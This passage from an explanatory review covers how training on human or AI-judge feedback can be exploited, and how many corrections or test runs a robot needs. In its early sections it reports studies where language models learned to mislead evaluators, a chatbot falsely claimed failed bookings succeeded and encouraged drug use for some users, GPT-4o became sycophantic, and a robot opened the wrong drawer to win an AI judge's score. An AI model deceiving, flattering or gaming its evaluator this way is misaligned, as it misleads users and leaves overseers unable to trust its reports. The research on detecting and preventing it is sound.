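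Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute how far this applies to ordinary training. In a post for the ICLR blog track, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the reward model in the reading task was not given the passage, so it could only reward arguments for sounding right. The code also shortened the passages so much that about 86 to 88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. This left the language model little chance of becoming more accurate, though it could still become more persuasive.

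They then reran the version with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they kept the newer model but cut the same text again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little, but it may not explain all of the original result. They didn't test the other two settings or repeat the human study.

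Wen and colleagues reply in another version of the post, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say that shortened texts are common in practice and that a person with little time couldn't check a long passage either.

People did approve more wrong answers from the trained models, and the critics accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. The size of the effect in a normal system remains uncertain. It is probably largest when the judge can't check the result and the system can't easily produce a good one. A robot might be in that position if its user can't see near misses and its sensors are too poor to avoid them.

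### Training on the user's thumbs-up

A system usually has little information about its evaluator, but users may tell a chatbot a lot about themselves. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied how a model might use this information by training chatbots on feedback from users simulated by other language models.

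One chatbot had a booking tool that always failed, but the user couldn't see the failure. The chatbot tended to get a bad rating when it reported the error. After training, it often claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In a therapy setting, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful habits such as drug use. It learned to encourage those users while giving the others appropriate advice, so the average rating would not have revealed the problem.

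No real people took part, so the study can't show how often users would reward such behaviour. It does show that a system may learn the behaviour even if only a small group of users rewards it.

OpenAI had a related problem with real users in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings may therefore have been only part of the cause.

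Before the release, a small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the users' response. It later described this decision as "the wrong call". The trial was a poor check because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the training had rewarded.

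### The wrong drawer

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect in robots whose judge was an AI model. The researchers told a robot arm to open the middle drawer. The judge, Robometer, estimated the probability of success from eight images of each attempt. The researchers trained the robot in simulation and then tested it on a real arm, with 120 trials for each row of this table.

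| Training | Opened the right drawer | Failed and opened the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer's score | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Success and wrong-drawer failures both rose with Robometer as the judge. Wrong-drawer failures differed by 14 points between the two kinds of training, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. A second AI judge had a similar effect in simulation.

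Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, so it had looked like a good judge beforehand. But in most of the failures the robot achieved very little, which made them easy to recognise. When compared with wrong-drawer failures alone, successes scored higher 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

Training often limits how far a robot may depart from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, this gives

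new probability ∝ old probability × e^(k × score)

where k is the strength of the optimisation. The next table applies this formula to the robot's starting rates in simulation, with invented scores of 0.7 for the right drawer, 0.8 for the wrong one and 0.2 for any other failure.

| k | Right drawer | Wrong drawer | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| 1 | 23% | 21% | 56% |
| 5 | 37% | 50% | 12% |
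| 20 | 14% | 86% | 0% |

Up to k = 5, a designer who tracks only the success rate sees steady improvement, because attempts that open either the right or the wrong drawer replace attempts that achieved little. With stronger optimisation, wrong-drawer attempts replace right-drawer ones too. This result depends on a small difference in the judge's scores. If the judge instead gave 0.8 to the right drawer and 0.7 to the wrong one, wrong-drawer failures would rise to 29% at k = 5 and fall to 10% at k = 20.

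So more optimisation doesn't always make a system worse. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used the same formula to study whether language models agree with users' false beliefs. In roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts they tested, reward models gave agreement a higher average score than correction. When the researchers generated several answers to those prompts and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy increased with the number of answers. On the other prompts, the same procedure reduced it.

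### A few settings or a whole policy

How much a judge's blind spot matters depends on what the training can change. Cosner and colleagues' walking robot had four adjustable settings and made at most 120 runs in front of its user. No combination of those settings would make the robot hide a collision from the camera, and an engineer could inspect all four settings.

Luo and colleagues adjusted 251.7 million parameters over about 5,000 attempts in each training run. These parameters determined the robot's whole policy, the rule for choosing its actions. The training could therefore produce many more kinds of behaviour, including some that nobody had thought to check.

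Heavy optimisation can also make rare behaviour common. Choosing among existing candidates can only select behaviour that at least one of them already shows. But in repeated training, each round starts from the result of the last, so a very rare behaviour can become frequent enough for the next round to build on. In three of Williams and colleagues' four settings, the chatbots started out almost entirely harmless but learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds.

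Tuning a few settings is safer for these reasons, but it isn't risk-free. A user who can't see how close the walking robot comes to an obstacle behind it may choose settings that leave too little room there. The designer can limit the damage by offering only settings that are acceptable even if the user chooses badly. Nobody can check every possible result for a policy with millions of parameters.

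### Measures that the training didn't use

One remedy is to check the trained system with a measure whose errors are unrelated to the judge's. In the model with 100 controllers, a second judge with independent errors would give the winner about 1.8 on average, which would show that the first score was inflated. For a delivery robot, the second measure might be its distance from people, recorded by wall sensors.

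A safety test has to cover the situations where the problem occurs. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity on their harmful chatbots, and the scores often barely changed. Adding general safety examples to the training improved the scores but didn't remove much of the harmful behaviour. They also used another language model to filter out harmful conversations before training. The booking assistant then stopped lying that bookings had succeeded, but more often steered users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. When a check is used to select training data, the system can learn to exploit that check too.

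Designers can also look for trouble before training. Luo and colleagues propose sorting the untrained robot's attempts by outcome and comparing the judge's average score for each outcome. If a type of failure scores higher than the behaviour it could replace, training will probably make it more common. This prediction held in all nine studies where they tried it. In a cube-stacking task, they correctly predicted which of three layouts would cause trouble, and in that layout the rate of stacking the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%. The test is useful and takes little effort, but somebody has to think of the type of failure first.

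They also corrected the judge. Before scoring an attempt, they redrew its images with every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original position, so opening the wrong drawer earned the robot nothing. On the real arm, this training led to success in 18.3% of attempts and wrong-drawer failures in 10.8%, close to the results of training on true completion.

### Asking after the outcome is known

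Some bad outcomes become obvious later, so a designer can wait before asking for a rating. In its first statement on GPT-4o's sycophancy, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI partly blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Liang, Hu and colleagues tested delayed ratings in *RLHS* (2025). They trained one shopping assistant on ratings given straight after the conversation and another on ratings given after a simulation had shown how the purchase turned out. A language model supplied the training ratings.

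Two hundred people then used the assistants to shop for items with required features, such as a television with 8K resolution. They rated the assistant from 1 to 5, found out whether anything they had bought met the requirement, and rated it again.

| Assistant trained on | First rating | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

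The first ratings were almost identical, so a designer who looked only at them would have missed the difference. Higher first ratings went with better purchases for the assistant trained on simulated outcomes (p = 0.0005), but the researchers found no significant relationship for the other assistant (p = 0.47). This comes close to showing directly that training on satisfaction can stop satisfaction from tracking what the designer cares about.

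Waiting works here because every buyer soon learns whether the television has the right resolution. It would help much less with rare injuries, since almost every user would look back on a trip that went well. The simulation must also not depend on what the assistant tells the user. Otherwise, the assistant could earn good ratings by making false promises that the simulation treats as true.

### Helping the judge see more

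A better-informed judge makes smaller errors, which leaves less for training to exploit. If the standard deviation of the error in the 100-controller model fell by half, the winner's expected true safety would rise from 1.8 to 2.2 and make up 80% of its score instead of half. Asking separately about safety, as in the racing game, changes the question but doesn't show the user anything new. In the grasping task, the developers added thick white lines to the image so evaluators could judge depth, which solved that particular problem.

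For harder tasks, a second AI system could point out faults. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a language model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. In one version, the judge was given only the solution. In the other, it was also given a critic's argument that the solution was wrong, and the critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

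Without the critic, the judge's verdicts became less accurate as training continued, and the solver's accuracy eventually fell while its reward kept rising. With the critic, the judge stayed about as reliable as before, and the solver maintained its accuracy for much longer. Peak accuracy rose only modestly, from 72.6% without the critic to 74.7% with it, compared with 77.3% for training on the correct answers.

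In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer arguments and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. The researchers fixed this with limits of up to 150 words, though a short critique can leave out details that the judge needs. A critic for a delivery robot might replay the moment when the robot came closest to a person. It would need similar limits, because a critic rewarded for every rejection could make harmless trips look dangerous.

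## How many rounds of feedback are enough?

Feedback takes up people's time, so a designer will want to know in advance how much of it a robot needs. Sometimes a few rounds are enough. Suppose a delivery robot has to learn how far to stay from its owner, and the right distance is somewhere between 0 and 160 cm. It tries 80 cm, and the owner waves it away. The right distance must be more than 80 cm, so the robot tries 120 cm next. Each correction halves the range, so five of them narrow it to 5 cm without the owner ever having to name a distance.

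Xie and colleagues extended this idea to safety limits with several unknown numbers, and proved a bound on how many corrections their method needs.

### Planning with an unknown limit

Their robots use model predictive control. The robot uses a model of its own motion to plan a short series of actions, carries out only the first one, and then plans again from wherever it ends up. It looks for the plan with the lowest cost J (which might combine the energy used and the distance left to the goal) among the plans that meet a safety constraint:

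g(plan) ≤ 0

An engineer writes g as a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of the plan:

g = φ₀ + θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θᵣφᵣ

The robot has to learn the r weights, θ₁ to θᵣ. The first feature has a fixed weight of 1, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number wouldn't change the constraint.

In practice, the planner minimises a combined score:

B = J − γ ln(−g)

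The second term grows without limit as the plan approaches the boundary at g = 0, so the plan stays on the safe side. A larger γ keeps it farther from the boundary.

### How a correction rules out constraints

The robot starts with a box of possible weights, for example all those between −6 and 2. It picks one set of weights from the box and acts as if they were the user's. Its plan minimises B for these weights, so a tiny nudge in any direction would make almost no difference to B. If the user pushes the robot to the left, this indicates that a nudge to the left would lower B under the user's own weights. The robot can therefore discard all the weights for which that nudge would raise B.

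Because g is a weighted sum, the boundary between the discarded and remaining weights is straight, forming a line for two weights and a plane for three. It passes through the point the robot was using. The robot also discards any weights that would already make its current plan unsafe, because it assumes that people step in before the danger.

If the robot's point is near a corner of the region, a cut through it may remove only a sliver. A point near the middle guarantees a large cut whichever way the user pushes. The exact centre of mass is very hard to compute when there are many weights, so the robot instead finds the largest ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that fits inside the region and uses its centre. A cut through this centre removes at least half of the ellipsoid. The rest of the region can't extend very far beyond the ellipsoid, or a larger one would fit. Using an earlier result by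 Sergei Tarasov, Xie and colleagues conclude that each correction removes at least 1/r of the region's volume, where r is the number of weights. With five weights, that is at least a fifth.

The bound follows from comparing two volumes. After i corrections, the region has at most (1 − 1/r)ⁱ times the volume of the box, V₀. But if the method's assumptions hold, no correction ever removes the weights that the user would accept. If those include a ball of radius ρ, the region can't become smaller than that ball, whose volume is τρʳ (τ is the volume of a ball of radius 1, which is π for two weights). The robot must therefore find acceptable weights within

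K = ln(τρʳ / V₀) / ln(1 − 1/r)

corrections, rounded up.

### What the proof assumes

- Some weighted sum of the engineer's features expresses what the user means by safe, and the box contains a whole ball of acceptable weights.
- The user may change their mind from moment to moment, but only within the set of acceptable weights.
- The robot has the right cost J and an accurate model of its own motion, and its planner finds at least a local minimum of B.
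- The user gives corrections in terms of the robot's own actions, such as steering, or an interface translates them.
- The user steps in while the robot's plan is still safe by their standards.
- Corrections point the right way on average. For all the weights in the ball, the average correction must not raise B.

The assumption about direction is the most important, although it seems mild because half of all possible directions satisfy it and the size of the correction doesn't matter. The algorithm makes a cut after every correction, as if that correction were the average, and never restores what it has removed. If one correction in 20 wrongly removed the acceptable weights, the chance of getting through 16 corrections without such a mistake would be 44%.

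### Two simulated cases

In the first test, a motor had to swing a pendulum upright without violating a hidden constraint on its angle and speed. In the second, a robot arm with two joints had to reach through a narrow corridor. A program given the correct constraint simulated the user.

| | Pendulum | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown weights | 2 | 5 |
| Side of the starting box | 8 | 6 |
| Radius of the acceptable ball | 0.02 | 0.2 |
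| Value of the formula before rounding | 15.6 | 68.8 |
| Bound on corrections, K | 16 | 69 |
| Corrections needed | 11.8 on average | 25 to 30 |

Xie and colleagues give a bound of 17.28 for the pendulum instead of 15.6 because they left out π. Their formula is also slightly too optimistic for two weights. It implies that every cut removes at least half of the region, but if the region is a triangle, a cut through the centre of the largest ellipse inside it can leave five-ninths. If that were the worst case, the bound would be 19. In the ten runs they plot, the robot always got close enough to the true weights within 17 corrections, so these errors affect the proof much more than the practical result.

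For the arm, the bound is more than twice the number of corrections needed. If each correction had halved the region, 23 corrections would have shrunk it to the size of the acceptable ball. The actual corrections came fairly close to halving the region, while the bound allows for the worst possible cut every time.

The ellipsoid made little difference to the average number of corrections. In the pendulum task, the robot needed an average of 11.9 corrections when it instead picked a random point in the remaining region, though the number varied more from run to run.

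They also compared their cutting method with gradient matching, which treats the size and direction of each correction as an exact measurement of how B changes and needed 240 corrections on average. Some of this gap probably comes from the settings. The optimiser used for gradient matching typically changes each weight by no more than about 0.02 per correction. If it started from the same point as the cutting method, one weight had to change by 3, which would take about 150 corrections however informative they were. Larger steps might have narrowed the gap, but the cutting method's advantage is large enough that some would probably remain.

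### Fifteen people and a watering pot

Fifteen students then taught simulated robots in two games, steering a drone through a gate in one and guiding a robot arm through a slot in the other. The robots could not detect the gate or the slot, so they had to learn from the students' key presses how to avoid hitting either. The same students later pushed a real robot arm with their hands to teach it to pour water into a sink while moving past the sink.

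| | Drone | Simulated arm | Pouring robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 150 | 150 | 75 |
| Maximum corrections per trial | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| Success rate | 89.3% | 89.3% | 84.0% |
| Average corrections in successful trials | 15.7 | 16.5 | 6.9 |

These are good results for beginners. Most failures came from corrections in the wrong direction, which is consistent with the 44% calculation. In one failed trial, the student told the drone to go up at the start and could never undo the mistake. The researchers suggest making less drastic cuts or filtering out suspicious corrections.

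However, the bound doesn't explain the success in the games, because each constraint had 20 weights. Even if the acceptable ball were the largest one that fits in the box, the formula would give K = 342, even though the robot's first guess would already be right, since the ball and the box would have the same centre. After the 25 corrections the students could make, the proof guarantees only that at most 28% of the box remains.

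The students succeeded with so few corrections because the drone didn't have to learn the whole constraint. It had to fly through the gate six times in a row towards targets that were all higher than the gate, so the students mostly corrected it near the top edge. On average, the constraint it learned matched the top edge well but not the bottom one, and Xie and colleagues expect the drone would fail with a target below the gate.

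The pouring trial is more informative about satisfaction because the researchers measured the result afterwards. The pot's nozzle stayed sealed during the lesson. Once the student was satisfied, the researchers opened it and weighed the water that landed in the sink, counting more than 50 grams as a success. This measured whether the robot poured enough water into the sink but not whether it spilled any, so a robot that poured 60 grams into the sink and 60 onto the floor would have passed. The researchers don't report how many of the 12 failures involved a satisfied student.

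They suggest that pouring took fewer corrections than the games because it may have allowed a wider range of acceptable motions, and because people can judge a robot's position better in a room than on a screen.

### When no constraint fits

A designer might choose a box that doesn't contain the user's weights. Each correction then cuts the region and keeps the side nearest to those weights, so the region ends up against a wall of the box, with its volume shrinking towards zero. After K − 1 corrections, the algorithm therefore checks whether its current point is very close to a wall. If it is, the algorithm reports that the box is probably wrong.

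Xie and colleagues tested this on the pendulum with a smaller box, in which no weight could exceed 0.8. One of the true weights was 1, so the true weights lay outside the box. The robot's point moved steadily towards the edge of the box, and the algorithm stopped after seven corrections.

This warning is useful because many learning programs would settle on the best wrong answer. But the proof covers only the case where the box is too small and acceptable weights exist somewhere outside it. If the engineer left out a feature, such as whether an object is fragile, there may be no acceptable weights anywhere. The user's corrections could then contradict each other, and the region could shrink to nothing far from any wall. Acceptable weights near a wall could also set off a false alarm.

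The check also comes late, after at least 341 corrections if there are 20 weights. A user can end the process much sooner by saying they're satisfied, and the robot then keeps its current weights without having reached either of the outcomes in the proofs.

### Counting comparisons

Designers who use pairwise comparisons can make a similar calculation. Li and colleagues' delivery robot had 171 possible sets of weights for its three objectives. A perfect answer to a yes-or-no question can at best halve the possibilities, so identifying the right set takes at least eight answers in the worst case. Their simulated user needed only three updates because the robot only had to find the right path, not the exact weights.

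This minimum grows slowly as objectives are added. With ten objectives and the same step size, there are 92,378 possible sets of weights, but 17 perfect answers could still be enough.

Users don't always answer accurately, though, so a question that splits the possibilities evenly can be a very bad one to ask. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that could reach for a plate at any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second. To halve the range, it asks whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, a difference hardly anyone could notice.

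A common method called volume removal chooses the question expected to rule out the largest share of the possibilities for what the user wants. Showing the user the same clip twice provably gets the highest possible score on this measure. The user is equally likely to pick either copy, whatever their preferences, so the formula counts the answer as ruling out half of the possibilities, even though the robot learns nothing from it.

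### When another question isn't worth asking

Bıyık and colleagues instead choose the question with the highest expected information gain:

information gain = robot's uncertainty about the answer − user's own uncertainty about the answer

The best question is one whose answer the robot can't predict but the user can easily give. The robot subtracts a penalty from each question's value, for instance for the user's time, and stops asking when the penalty exceeds the value of even the best question.

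Suppose a robot assigns equal probability to its user wanting a wide or a narrow gap, and assumes the user will pick the one they want 90% of the time. The first question provides an expected 0.53 bits of information, where one bit is the information in a perfect answer when two options are equally likely. After one answer, asking again provides an expected 0.21 bits. If the second answer matches the first, the expected gain from a third question is only 0.03 bits. If the robot asks only when the expected gain is more than 0.1 bits, it stops after two matching answers, with a probability of about 99% that they show what the user wants. If the two answers conflict, the probabilities return to 50/50 and the robot asks again.

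The researchers proved that this is the best time to stop if the goal is to maximise total information minus total cost. Later questions are expected to add no more than the best one available now, so continuing in the hope of a better one makes no sense. In tests with 100 simulated users per task, the rule stopped close to the best point.

Real people also compared the two kinds of question, 15 of them in two simulated tasks and 12 in a task with a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in a random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those questions. The stopping rule was not tested on these participants.

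The rule works well for matters of taste, but it has a serious weakness for safety because bits measure uncertainty, not harm. In the example, the robot stops with about a 1% chance of being wrong. That is fine if the gap is between the robot and a bookcase, but if it is between the robot and a crawling baby, a third question is well worth a few seconds of the user's time, even though it provides only 0.03 bits. A designer could fix this by weighing the time a question takes against the expected harm it would prevent, but this requires an estimate of that harm.

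### A reward for every situation

The drone's constraint was reliable only near the top of the gate. *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) calculates how many comparisons it takes to learn what a person wants in every situation, including those the robot doesn't normally encounter. Preferences learned this way can be reused in a different robot or a changed environment, but learning them takes far more feedback.

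One simple case is a world with a fixed number of steps, where each combination of a situation and an action has its own reward at every step. If the user always answers correctly, the program has to find the full ranking of these combinations for each step. It has to ask about every pair if it must choose all its questions in advance, but it needs fewer comparisons if it can choose each question after receiving the previous answer, because the problem then becomes sorting a list.

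The table applies this to tasks with five steps. The last column uses the standard minimum for sorting.

| Situations and actions | Questions chosen in advance | Questions chosen one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 180 | at least 95 |
| 5 and 5 | 1,500 | at least 420 |
| 7 and 7 | 5,880 | at least 1,045 |

These worlds are tiny. A home divided into a 10 × 10 grid, with four possible moves from each square, would need almost 2,900 comparisons for a single step.

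Leaving out even one necessary comparison can cause a large error in the reward. If two actions are next to each other in the ranking and nobody compares them directly, no combination of other answers can show which is better. Drago and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the resulting error can be as large as the whole reward scale. Most missing comparisons would do much less damage, but a designer can't tell in advance which ones matter.

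Noisy answers make things much worse. If users follow the Bradley–Terry model, the number of comparisons that the researchers' proof requires grows with

(situations × actions)⁴ / (ε²V²)

where ε is the acceptable error. V is the smallest value of p(1 − p) among the questions, where p is the chance that the user picks the first option. Doubling the number of situations therefore multiplies the requirement by 16. V is highest, at 0.25, when the user is torn between the options. If they pick one option 99% of the time, V falls to about 0.01 and the requirement rises more than 600-fold.

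The advice to ask easy questions applies when the goal is to find out which option a person prefers, but Drago and colleagues also want to know by how much. The score gap between two options is much smaller for a user who picks the better one 99% of the time than for one who picks it 99.9% of the time, but it takes hundreds of answers to tell these users apart. This is a problem for safety because people almost always choose a normal trip over a crash, so comparisons quickly show that the crash is worse but are slow to show how much worse.

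In their simulations, the researchers first ran a procedure to find a good set of questions. Even in the smallest world, with the loosest setting, the procedure went through its list an average of 342 times, and each pass contained at least eight questions for every step. The program started to estimate the reward only after this procedure had finished.

No robot that learns from people could work this way, so designers assume that similar situations have similar rewards, or describe every situation with a few features, as Xie and colleagues did. The robot then needs to ask far fewer questions, but its answer for a situation nobody asked about comes from the designer's assumption.

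### Choosing the kind of question

Learning more from each round of feedback also reduces the number needed. *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (Anand, Nwagwu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that can switch between six types of feedback, including approvals, corrections, rankings and demonstrations. It groups similar situations and asks more often about the groups where its predictions have been wrong. It then picks a type of feedback based on how much information it provides, how much effort it takes and how likely the user is to respond.

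Some types of feedback provide much more information than others. If a robot has four possible actions and asks the user to approve one, it learns about that action only. If the user corrects it, the robot labels the action the user chose as acceptable and the other three as unacceptable, so it gets four labels from one response. But some of those labels may be false, since the user might have been happy with two of the actions, and counting rounds alone would not reveal these errors.

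The robot stops asking for feedback when it has used up its question budget, or when the gap between its predictions and the user's labels falls below a threshold. In simulations, stopping at the threshold used less of the budget and led to about as few side effects, such as broken vases, as using all of it.

That is a sensible way to avoid unnecessary questions. But the threshold measures agreement with the user, and Anand and colleagues assume the user's feedback is always accurate. If a user doesn't know that a cleaning fluid is corrosive, the robot could agree with them perfectly and stop asking for feedback early.

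### How much people can put up with

Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, asked people to compare 50 pairs of simulated drives, with eight participants in each of two scenarios, a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing. All the drives obeyed the traffic rules, so the answers were needed only to identify which driving style people liked. After learning from 35 pairs, their method correctly predicted 77% of the remaining answers for the stop sign and 91% for the crossing.

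Even so, they concluded that 50 pairs "could be overwhelming" and that asking for hundreds at once is impractical. This is their impression, not a measurement of fatigue, and the limit surely depends on the task. A correction takes a moment while the robot is moving anyway, but a comparison requires watching two clips and remembering the first.

In the stop-sign scenario, participants answered the same 50 questions twice. The learning methods were worse at predicting the answers of participants who were less consistent. Designers could detect fatigue by repeating a few early questions later, and stop for the day when the answers begin to change.

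Asking a tired user for more feedback achieves little. In the example with two possible gaps, the first answer gave 0.53 bits of information because the user was right 90% of the time. If tiredness reduces that to 70%, an answer gives only 0.12 bits, so the robot needs more than four of them to replace one from a rested user. With the cutting method, a tired user's answer can be worse than none, because a single mistake can permanently remove the right constraint.

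### Why a low failure rate takes longer to establish

| Goal | Feedback or runs |
|---|---|
| Teach a drone to pass through a gate towards a few targets (Xie and colleagues) | About 16 corrections |
| Predict which of two legal drives a person prefers (Karagulle and colleagues) | 35 comparisons for 77 to 91% accuracy |
| Rank every action in a tiny world with perfect answers (Drago and colleagues) | 95 to 180 comparisons |
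| Show that a robot fails at most once in 1,000 runs | About 3,000 runs without a failure |

The last row is much larger because an uneventful run provides so little information. A good question about preferences has two fairly likely answers, so either one rules out many possibilities. Suppose a robot either never fails or fails once in 1,000 trips, and both are equally likely. A trip without a failure is almost certain in both cases, so it barely changes the odds. On average, watching one trip provides about 0.0005 bits, roughly a thousandth of the information from the first answer about the gap.

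The difference grows as the designer demands more precision. Corrections can keep halving the remaining uncertainty, so learning the pendulum's weights ten times more precisely raises the bound only from 16 corrections to 23. Clean runs can't do this, so showing that a robot's failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many runs.

A robot also doesn't need to know a user's preferences fully to act on them, since any set of weights that produces the right path is enough for the current errand. But a failure rate covers every errand, including those where these sets of weights would produce different paths. It also depends on things the user's preferences can't affect, such as worn brakes.

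Learning the user's preferences and counting accidents are therefore best planned separately. Only the user can say how close is too close, and a few dozen corrections may be enough to find out. Sensors can do most of the counting of falls and collisions over 3,000 trips, because it doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. The corrections should come first because each one changes the robot that the trips are meant to test.

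## How does the stopping point change what is guaranteed?

Suppose a delivery robot has just made ten trips without a problem. If the designer had planned to test this version of the robot on exactly ten trips, the result would put a 95% upper bound of 26% on its failure probability. If the designer had instead kept adjusting and retesting the robot until ten trips in a row went well, the same ten trips would prove much less. The two cases differ in their stopping rule, the condition that ends the collection of feedback.

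### Four reasons to stop

| Stopping rule | What it establishes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of rounds | The designer didn't stop because the results looked good | Whether the robot has learned enough |
| Convergence | More feedback of the same kind would change little | Whether the robot settled on the right answer |
| Questions no longer worth their cost | By the robot's own model of the user, no further question would repay the user's time | How much harm a remaining error could do |
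| A satisfied user | The user saw nothing they wanted to change | Whatever the user didn't see or couldn't judge |

With a fixed number of rounds, the results can't affect when the process ends, which keeps the statistics simple. But this rule seems crude, because the robot has more to learn from some users than from others. Stopping when the robot's answer converges, or when another question isn't worth asking, is more efficient, but both rules rely on the robot's model. If the model is wrong, the robot can settle on a bad answer, or stop asking because it is confident in one.

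When a program recommends something, the natural point to stop is when the user is satisfied. Campigotto, Battiti and Passerini (2015), in *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains*, describe a program that could help someone choose a house by asking them to compare pairs of houses. They call the user's satisfaction with the current recommendation the "most obvious termination condition". They also acknowledge that they can't prove how good the recommendation is according to the user's true preferences.

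Learning the wrong rule hardly matters when a program is choosing a house. Suppose a buyer objects only to houses that are noisy, dark and damp all at once. A program that has learned to avoid all noisy houses has the wrong rule, but it will still find a house the buyer likes, and the buyer can inspect that house before paying for it. A robot's owner, however, approves a few trips and then relies on the same rule for later ones. If the robot has learned to avoid the rug at the top of the stairs instead of the stairs themselves, its owner will be satisfied at first, but the robot could fall once somebody moves the rug.

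### When a satisfied user ends the lesson

According to the proof, Xie and colleagues' robot needs at most K corrections. After an emergency stop, the user restarts the robot from a safe position, and the stop neither counts as a correction nor changes the weights. If the user is satisfied before making K corrections, the algorithm returns the current weights at once.

Under the theorem's assumptions, at least one set of weights that the robot tries before reaching K is acceptable to the user. The theorem doesn't identify which one, so it doesn't guarantee that the weights in place when the user stops are acceptable. If the user leaves after five corrections, the acceptable weights may be ones that the robot would have tried after the ninth.

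To certify the returned weights, the proof would also have to assume that the user always notices something to correct when the weights are unacceptable. Xie and colleagues don't assume this. They say that motion under unacceptable weights "might not be safe at certain time" in the user's view, so a robot with such weights can look safe for as long as the user watches.

Suppose the user in the pendulum task had left after five corrections. Even if each correction had halved the region of possible weights, the remaining region would have been about 1,600 times as large as the acceptable one. The robot could still have been using acceptable weights, and the lack of further corrections would be some evidence that it was. But the theorem would not strengthen that evidence, which comes from what the user watched.

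Continuing to K doesn't fully solve the problem either. The algorithm then returns the last weights it tried, but the theorem covers only some of the weights tried along the way. The last weights are probably close, because by then the remaining region is hardly larger than the acceptable one. In practice, though, a user with no complaints has no corrections left to give, and inventing some would break the assumption that corrections point the right way on average.

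A successful lesson in the drone game ended with six clean flights, which establish little about how often the drone would fail. Even if the drone had no longer been changing, they would give an upper bound of 39% on its failure probability, and only for targets above the gate, like those in the lesson. The evidence is weaker than that because the students could keep correcting the drone until six flights went well.

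A simple fix is for the designer to freeze the weights once the user is satisfied, then test the robot on new runs chosen to resemble its future use. The ordinary bound for clean runs then applies regardless of why the user stopped, because the test did not influence the training. A problem arises if the robot fails the test and goes back for more training.

### Ten clean runs, again and again

Suppose the owner watches ten new trips after every update and stops at the first batch without a failure. A robot that fails on 30% of its trips has only a 2.8% chance of completing any one batch cleanly. If the updates don't improve it, the chance that at least one of 20 batches is clean is

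1 − (1 − 0.7¹⁰)²⁰ = 44%

After that clean batch, a designer who ignored the earlier batches would report with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 26%. For this robot, that report is false, and the process would lead to it 44% of the time, although a 95% confidence level should limit such errors to 5%.

Real updates may improve the robot, which would make a bad version less likely to pass the test. But the designer can't assume that improvement, because the test is meant to find out whether it happened.

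One solution is to divide the permitted 5% error equally among the 20 rounds, which leaves 0.25% for each. Each batch then needs 20 clean trips instead of ten to keep the bound at 26%. The number doubles because 0.0025 is the square of 0.05. This works even if each update depends on everything that happened earlier, as long as every batch contains only trips made after the latest update. In the worst case, the owner watches 400 trips instead of 200.

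A designer who doesn't know how many rounds there will be can use shrinking shares. One option is to give round k a share of

5% / (k(k + 1))

The shares are 2.5%, 0.83%, 0.42% and so on, and never add up to more than 5%. The robot would need 13 clean trips to pass in the first round and 31 in the twentieth, so an owner who is hard to satisfy has to watch longer tests in later rounds.

Statisticians face the same problem whenever they check the results of a study before it ends. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) simulates studies of two groups with no real difference between them. When the researcher checked 100 times and stopped at the first result that passed the usual 5% test, 37.6% of the studies ended in a false positive. With a method based on e-values, which remains valid however often the researcher checks, 2.2% did.

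### Tests that allow stopping at any time

An e-value is a nonnegative number calculated from data, and it averages at most 1 if the claim being tested is true. *Safe Testing* (Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen, 2020) explains it as a bet against the claim. A ticket costs $1 and pays out the e-value in dollars. If the claim is true, buying tickets doesn't make money on average. The chance of a payout of at least $20 is then at most 5%, because a higher chance would push the average payout above $1. A large payout is therefore evidence that the claim is false.

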